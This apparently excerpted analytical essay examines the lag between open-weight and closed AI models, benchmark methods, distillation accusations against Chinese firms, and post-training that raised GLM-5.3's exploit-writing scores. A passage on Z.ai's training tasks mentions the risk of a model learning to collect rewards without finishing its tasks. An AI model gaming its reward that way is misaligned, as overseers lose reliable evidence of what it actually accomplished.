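Researchers also need a scale that stays the same for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. Companies that average several tests keep replacing the old tests. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and the stronger Fable 5.1 scored about 53, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

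Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with this. The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. In a simple version of the method, a model with capability $C$ taking a benchmark with difficulty $D$ should score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

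where $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The software looks for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the known results at once. Exam designers use the same idea, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. Raschka's scale, the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, also uses it.

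With $\alpha$ set at 0.2, two hypothetical models with capabilities of 150 and 158 would score 50% and 83% on a benchmark of difficulty 150. On an easier benchmark, of difficulty 130, they would score 98.2% and 99.6%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 33 percentage points on the first benchmark and less than 2 on the second, so a shrinking gap in percentage points may only mean that the benchmark has become too easy.

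The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and fits the other scores relative to those two. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's table. The best closed model before November 2025, GPT-5 Pro, scored slightly lower, at 150.21. The first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

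Tiny differences in score can change these estimates of lag a lot. Zhipu released GLM-5.1 two weeks before Kimi K2.6, and it scored 149.94. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.00, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points more, the first closed model above it would have been GPT-5 Pro, released in October, and the lag would have been six months. Epoch's range of uncertainty for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference of 0.07 points could easily be noise.

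Epoch therefore counts an open model as having caught up even if its score is slightly below the closed model's. It randomly resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates every score each time, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. It then calculates the lag for each day, which averaged four months from January to May 2026.

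That rule favors open models, since one that scores lower in 94% of the recalculations still counts as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the leading closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

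### Estimates from other tests

Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag for January 2023 to October 2025, averaging over levels of capability instead of days. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The 2026 figure of four months falls well inside that range, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that the lag has grown.

Several others used results from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), used the company's Intelligence Index to date each record-setting open model. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results from Epoch's own test of visual reasoning, which uses 60 photographs of people's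 progress in assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture.

| Measurement | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, counting near ties | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI, counting near ties | 4 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI, open model must score higher | 6 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
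| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | METR time horizons | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them use the same benchmarks and the same few models. The lag also differs between skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for cyberattacks at six to seven months as of October 2026.

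The result also depends on which open models count. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and the best US open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi.

Even for a single model, two careful measurements of the lag can differ. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In Epoch's table, the first closed model to score as high was OpenAI's o1, from 17 December 2024, a lag of 34 days. Raschka's comparison gives 130 days.

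### Public and private tests

Tuning a model to a public benchmark, or letting the questions leak into its training data, raises its score more than its usefulness. Both are less likely with a private benchmark, whose questions the testers keep secret.

In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The comparison divided each benchmark into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level, which produced about 110 lags. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Epoch's own four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

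Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All the benchmarks the comparison classed as reasoning tests were private, so closed models may have a bigger lead in reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host with faulty software can lower a model's score. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models reach high scores sooner. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky first result. All of these would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

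But even private benchmarks consist mostly of tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers train heavily on such tasks. Closed companies also have more business customers, whose feedback can help them make their models better at ordinary work. Open models could therefore be further behind in everyday use than on any of these tests.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much benchmark scores can differ from users' experience. Artificial Analysis gave it 57, three points below Claude Fable 5, but found that its hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 might beat Fable 5 on their selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put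 K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Raschka's index had it 95 days behind.

Mowshowitz's figure is a personal judgement, made when few people had used K3 much. But both it and the preferences of Cloutier and colleagues fit the private tests better than the public ones. Six months or more is probably a better guess than three for how long it will take an open model to do the same work as a closed one.

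### Catch-up times in three eras

In the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier and colleagues made the boldest claim that open models are catching up faster. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose a few benchmarks for each, such as school mathematics for the first and long programming tasks for the latest. For each benchmark, they set the era's best result at 100 and scaled the other results to match, then averaged the scores across benchmarks. They ran most of the tests themselves.

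Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era, and found that the time halved from one era to the next. In the first era, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 in mid-2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

They give 8.5 months for the second era, so halving implies about 17 for the first. That fits a clock that starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last row below divides each catch-up time by the average interval between closed releases:

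| | Early scaling | Reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Open model that matched it | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Kimi K2.6 |
| Months to match | About 17 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Average days between closed releases | 213 | 120 | 51 |
| Closed releases in that time | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Open developers took far fewer months to catch up in each successive era, but closed companies were also releasing models more often, so the number of closed releases in that time didn't fall. A customer who waited for an open model to match Opus 4.5 missed about as many new closed models as one who waited for an open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. Counting releases is also a rough measure, because a new release may be a smaller improvement than it was in 2023.

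The trend also depends heavily on which closed model starts each era. Cloutier and colleagues started the third era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on their benchmarks. The first open model to match GPT-5.2, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, took six months, which would make the lag only about 30% shorter in the third era than in the second. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. If the first era started with GPT-4o, the lag would not shrink between the first era and the second, and it would be only 20% to 36% shorter by the third, depending on which closed model starts that era.

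The choice of tests also matters. In Epoch's table, Mixtral 8x22B had passed the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. Catch-up times in months probably fell between 2023 and 2026, but three eras with debatable starting points are not enough to show that they halved regularly.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Dborin's title comes from another such trend. The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this forecast seriously and repeated the analysis on the 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had barely changed. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measurement on a related index.

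Mozilla's figures lead to a similar forecast. In its analysis, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed doubling, and open models gain

$$\frac{1}{3.9} - \frac{1}{5.5} \approx 0.075$$

of a doubling on closed ones each month. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

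Much of the disagreement about the trend comes from the choice of starting date. A trend line that starts with DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, will usually show the lag shrinking, while one that starts with DeepSeek R1, released less than four weeks later, will show it holding steady or growing. On yaroslavvb's chart the lag was widest at V3, which was 9.8 months behind. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Mozilla's July report had a similar pattern, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026.

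The lags of the releases Raschka names follow no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. The shortest lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November 2026, was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's more than two years earlier.

Since early 2025, the lag on broad public tests has mostly varied between two and six months, with no steady trend. Open models have narrowed the gap considerably in coding. Private tests suggest that the overall lag has grown since R1, but there is less data from them.

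The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Epoch's index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Four months of progress equals 4.7 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when AI was advancing faster.

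### Models without public scores

All these lags start when a company releases a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models that reached the same scores earlier. Epoch leaves out any model without enough public results, and its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and without a score. The lags therefore understate how far ahead the leading companies are and how long a capability exists before the public can download it, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. They are still the right figures for a customer choosing between released products.

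Missing scores can also make open models look worse. In October 2025, Epoch warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was because it had not scored recent open models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. Its May 2026 table had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. That model had the smallest lag on yaroslavvb's chart, 2.2 months.

### From data centres to gaming PCs

Kimi K3 is even harder to run at home than Kimi K2.5. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take nearly 50 of them. Mozilla's setup for K3 uses at least 64 specialised AI chips. A capability becomes easy to run at home only when someone fits it into a much smaller model.

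In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the copy of its analysis on the Longterm Wiki. These models had up to 40 billion parameters, which take up about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Epoch said this lag was consistent with its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size. In October 2025 it put the average lag for open models of any size at 3.5 months, which suggests that shrinking a capability to fit a gaming card took very roughly another three to eight months.

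Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the largest open models have grown a lot since then. On the hardware chart in Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best one that fitted on a single GPU scored 40, 23 points below. Both gaps are much larger than the three-point gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index, so the headline lag is a poor guide to what a person can run at home.

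People who don't need to run a model privately can rent access to a large one, and this has become much cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of performance similar to GPT-4's fell 50-fold in three years, from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in 2026, Business Standard reports. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced other companies to cut their prices in 2024.

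## What keeps the gap short?

Open-weight models could be staying within months of closed ones because many independent developers keep improving them, or because a few companies can afford to train large models and choose to publish the weights. How long the gap stays short depends on which explanation is right, because a few companies could decide within a year to stop publishing weights, while thousands of developers are unlikely to stop at once.

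### The companies behind the leading open models

In mid-2024, the strongest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Since then, Chinese companies have made most of the leading ones. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models. In 2026, the lead mostly passed between Moonshot's Kimi models and the GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai). OpenAI and Amazon have also released weights.

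These companies all pre-trained their own base models. Zhipu released its first language model in 2021, two years before LLaMA leaked, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). In August 2026, Zhipu's own staff turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by doing much more post-training on the same base. Cursor is the best-known outside company to have added a lot to an open base model, but it kept the resulting weights private, so its work did not shorten the lag.

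### What people do with released models

Hugging Face hosts about two million models, many of them modified versions of others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and found 191,072 recorded cases of one model being a fine-tune of another. The parent was itself a fine-tune in only 40,922 of those cases (21%), and the grandparent was too in 10,965 (6%). So about four-fifths of the fine-tunes started from an original model and not from someone else's improvement, much as the 2023 chatbot projects did. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The records are incomplete, since developers don't always say which model they started from.

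Most of the changes also seem to make models narrower. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and have documentation about half as long. They did not measure performance, but this pattern would fit people adapting a general model to one job.

The most popular derivatives mainly make models easier to run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads, compared with 14% for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team combined. Between 2023 and 2025, quantized (compressed) models rose from 1.1% to 12.2% of downloads of the most popular models, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.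 Far more people were downloading compressed copies than the stacked improvements expected in the Google memo.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether derivatives are better than the originals. They took 2,026 models from four families and gave them the same 2,500 questions on science, general knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics:

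| Family | Best official version | Its rank | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6% | About 57th of 479 | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 30th of 650 | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 62nd of 280 | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 41st of 617 | 60.1% | 74.7% |

Only about 9% of the models beat the official version of their family, and the average model scored 11 to 18 points lower. Some derivatives were built for other tasks, and others were broken. Even the best derivatives of the two Qwen models improved little on the official versions. The best Qwen 7B derivative, picked from 650 candidates, led by 0.8 points. That lead could easily be luck, because a score of 78% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

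The Mistral derivatives did much better. The best gained 14 points overall, and in school mathematics the top score rose from 40.6% to 80.7%. Mistral 7B is the oldest of the four, from 2023, and its official version was weak at mathematics, so outsiders had more to fix. But even the best Mistral derivative scored lower than the official Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released the following year.

Developers also have trouble finding the good derivatives. Kahana and colleagues found that more than 90% of the top performers had no documentation of the skill they were best at, and that few people downloaded them. In the earlier illustration of the search, sharing helped because everyone started each round from the best result of the last, which they can't do if nobody knows which result is best.

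Outside teams have had clearer success with particular skills. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, and it scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that another group, Skywork, raised this to 69.8% with further reinforcement learning, about the same as DeepSeek's own model of twice the size. Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests are a reason for caution about such gains. The improvement gave people with modest hardware a better mathematics model, but it did not bring the best open model closer to the frontier, since R1 itself scored 79.8%.

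### Three ways to make up for less computing power

The few companies that may be keeping the lag short have far less computing power than their closed rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ho considers whether poorer companies could offset a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. An approach that helps rich and poor companies equally would leave the disadvantage at tenfold, so Ho asks whether each one helps the poorer companies more.

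Having little computing power does give a company a reason to invent cheaper methods. DeepSeek developed a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, for example. The usual method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to help predict how well an answer will score. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, GRPO instead has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others in the group:

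$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. This saves the cost of a second model. But DeepSeek published the method, so richer companies can use it too.

Ho doubts that poorer companies invent faster overall. Most of the computing that AI companies pay for goes into experiments, and a company with ten times as much can run more of them and test whether an idea still works at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Companies with plenty of computing also produced most of the field's biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

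Copying is quicker than inventing, because a company that knows something is possible can skip many dead ends. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the copier still has to run its own training, which may take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't remove most of the research cost. Closed companies can also copy open ones at least as easily, since open developers publish more.

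Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the poorer side. The follower learns from the answers of a model the leader has already paid to build, and the leader has no stronger public model to learn from. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this could produce a lag of a few months. If the leading companies' computing power, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold every year, a company with a gap of $G$ is $12 \log_{10} G$ months behind, so a tenfold gap means a lag of a year. If distillation makes the follower's computing go three times as far, the gap falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. If it goes five times as far, the lag is under four months. These figures depend heavily on the assumed growth.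 With fivefold growth a year, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of 17 months without distillation and nine months with the threefold saving. Still, the calculation suggests that the measured lag of three to seven months could arise without a large contribution from independent developers.

### How much distillation can transfer

DeepSeek published the best evidence on distillation when it trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's answers. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, consists of difficult science questions:

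| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics but lost more on the science questions. The loss grows as the models get smaller. This is much less visible on MATH-500, the easiest test, where the 7-billion-parameter model is only 4.5 points behind R1, compared with 24 points on AIME.

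Distillation was also far more effective than having a small model learn by trial and error. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone. The distillation used about 800,000 examples, which Ho puts at roughly 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training.

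But someone still had to train the teacher model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the V3 base model, without worked solutions from another model, and scored 77.9% on AIME, nearly as high as R1. So DeepSeek could build a strong reasoning model without directly imitating a closed one. It may have had some indirect help, since *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

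### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) recalls. The most detailed figures came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, an assumption Ho takes from Lambert, the totals would be:

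| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Programming, use of software tools |

MiniMax's total is more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, so it could plausibly have made a large difference to a model's post-training. DeepSeek's total is much smaller, but researchers can do a lot with a little well-chosen data, as s1 showed with 1,000 solutions. Anthropic also described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which could improve a model without copying any of Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,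 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately using synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of V3's pre-training, but that denial doesn't cover post-training or Claude. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic also accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, in a letter sent to two US senators that June. After American accusations about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

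In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their AI development. The agencies infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and don't estimate how much distillation improved any model. Their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain part of the list, but not how GPT-5 could have helped train the original R1.

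Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls its post defends, but it can see traffic that outsiders can't. The accounts and the volume of requests are fairly good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence that distillation explains most of the catch-up, because collecting billions of tokens doesn't show how much those tokens improved the models.

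### Release delays and purchased training tasks

Lambert thinks Chinese companies keep up more because of release timing than because of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to test and release a model, while Zhipu probably takes days. Suppose a closed company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. If a rival matches it in August and releases its own immediately, the public sees a lag of four months, although the rival was seven months behind. Open companies can also use those extra months to improve their benchmark scores.

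This probably accounts for some of the short lag, though Lambert is estimating the delays from outside the companies. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 was also slower than "days" suggests. The company let security partners test the model first and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement, which is still much faster than several months. If closed companies released models as soon as they finished them, the measured lag would grow even if open developers kept working at the same pace.

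A long release delay also limits distillation, since outsiders can't start collecting a model's answers to train on until the company releases it. Ho points out that closed companies could make distillation harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

Lambert's other main argument is about reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks together with the software that runs them and scores the results. An example is a program with a bug and tests that check the fix. Zhipu attributed GLM-5.3's gains to more environments, more varied tasks and more computing. A company can't get these simply by collecting Claude's answers, but it can buy them. Lambert reports that American data companies are selling environments to Chinese developers, perhaps including many that closed American companies also use, but he is unsure how large this market is.

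Some of the apparent catch-up may come from what the companies choose to work on. Zhipu's main GLM models handle only text, and Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading closed models, whose makers have to serve many kinds of customer. He also thinks Zhipu cares slightly more about public benchmarks, because good scores directly affect its share price. This fits the longer lags on private tests.

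Lambert and the security agencies disagree more about emphasis than about what companies do. A company can use Claude's answers to give a model a good start, then improve it with purchased environments and its own reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a comparison of two versions of a leading open model, one trained with distilled data and one without, which would settle the matter. In a typical case, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

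### What if the main publishers stopped?

A major publisher can change course quickly, as Meta has. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in an essay that open release was the way forward for AI. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, though it then said it would eventually offer open versions, according to Ho. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu went the other way, releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

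Meta's retreat did not make the lag much longer, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were already releasing stronger models. This is some evidence that open development can continue after losing its largest publisher. It continued because other companies with enough money to pre-train large models took over. Hobbyists who had fine-tuned Llama could switch to Qwen or Kimi, but they couldn't have built a replacement.

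The group that took over is also small, and most of it is in one country. Longpre and colleagues found that downloads became less concentrated for several years and then more concentrated again in 2025, as Chinese developers gained ground. If the leading Chinese companies all kept their next models closed, perhaps for revenue or on government orders, the best new open models might come from companies like Amazon. In Raschka's comparison, that would have lengthened the lag on 3 December 2026 from 93 days to 177.

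If companies stopped releasing open weights and nobody replaced them, the lag behind closed models would keep growing. Developers could keep improving the existing weights, perhaps substantially, since GLM-5.3 came from the same base as GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.3 took large-scale reinforcement learning, which few independent developers can afford. Capabilities already released would remain available, so a halt would mainly delay new ones.

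### How much credit open iteration deserves

Modified models from independent developers have barely helped the best open models catch up with the best closed ones. The leading open models of 2025 and 2026 came from companies that did their own pre-training and most of their own post-training, and derivatives are typically worse than the models they started from. Distillation, faster releases and skilled, well-funded teams have each helped more.

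Shared methods deserve more credit for the short gap. Moonshot used Muon and DeepSeek used YaRN, both developed partly by people working in public. Moonshot estimated that Muon halved the compute needed for training, which would equal about three and a half months of growth if growth were tenfold a year. The Stanford comparison found a saving of only about 10% for its largest model, which would equal two weeks. The lag would not change if closed companies also adopted Muon and gained as much from it.

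Open iteration has therefore probably shortened the lag by between zero and a few months, more likely in the lower half of that range, and mostly through published methods. It has a much larger effect on who can use a model. When Moonshot or Zhipu publishes weights that need a rack of servers, it is usually other developers who compress them, adapt them and make them run on cheaper machines.

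## Can a model become more dangerous after its weights are released?

A published set of weights doesn't change, but people can keep getting more out of it by training it further, connecting it to better tools, or letting it make more attempts at a task. A test on release day measures only what the model can do with the methods the testers used. The later gains can be large. In August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3, which differed from June's GLM-5.2 only in its post-training but scored more than twice as high on two tests of exploiting software vulnerabilities.

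### The same base model, two months later

Z.ai published these scores in its documentation and its model card:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | A newer version of the same test | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Z.ai Code Bench | Z.ai's private coding tasks | 23.4% | 34.5% |
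| CyberGym | Find vulnerabilities in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit real vulnerabilities | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Complete exploitation tasks within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The gain on CyberGym looks small partly because GLM-5.2 was already good at finding vulnerabilities. Even allowing for that, it improved more at exploiting them. If each score is a success rate, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6 on CyberGym and 3.7 on each of the two exploitation tests.

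Z.ai had added vulnerability discovery to the training tasks, so it expected the model to improve at it, but it was surprised by how quickly the model also learned to plan complete multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models in this area. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and completed 247 of the ExploitGym tasks. Two months of post-training had closed 56% of GLM-5.2's gap with Mythos on ExploitBench and 44% on ExploitGym.

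Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outsiders also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. That put it level with Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters. KrASIA reported that FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for real software.

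### Who could have done this?

Some of the tasks that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3's training would have taken an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model had to find out why a system for training AI models was slow, fix the problem, and show that the system ran faster without producing worse results.

The company needed more of these tasks than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build many of them from examples of real work. Another agent attempted each task to check that it was possible. The marking software had to accept a correct solution and reject an unfinished one, because otherwise the model could have learned to earn rewards without completing the tasks. People still had to do a meaningful amount of the work.

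A hobbyist would struggle to repeat this. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, and reinforcement learning requires the model to make many long attempts. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 quantized versions but only three fine-tunes. Kahana and colleagues' tests of smaller models also suggest that most independent fine-tuning doesn't improve general ability.

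A well-funded outside company could probably make a released model more dangerous by training it further, as Cursor's extensive training of Moonshot's weights suggests. GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence that outsiders could do this, because Z.ai already had the base model, the training software and the staff who had made GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have made the same improvement without publishing GLM-5.2.

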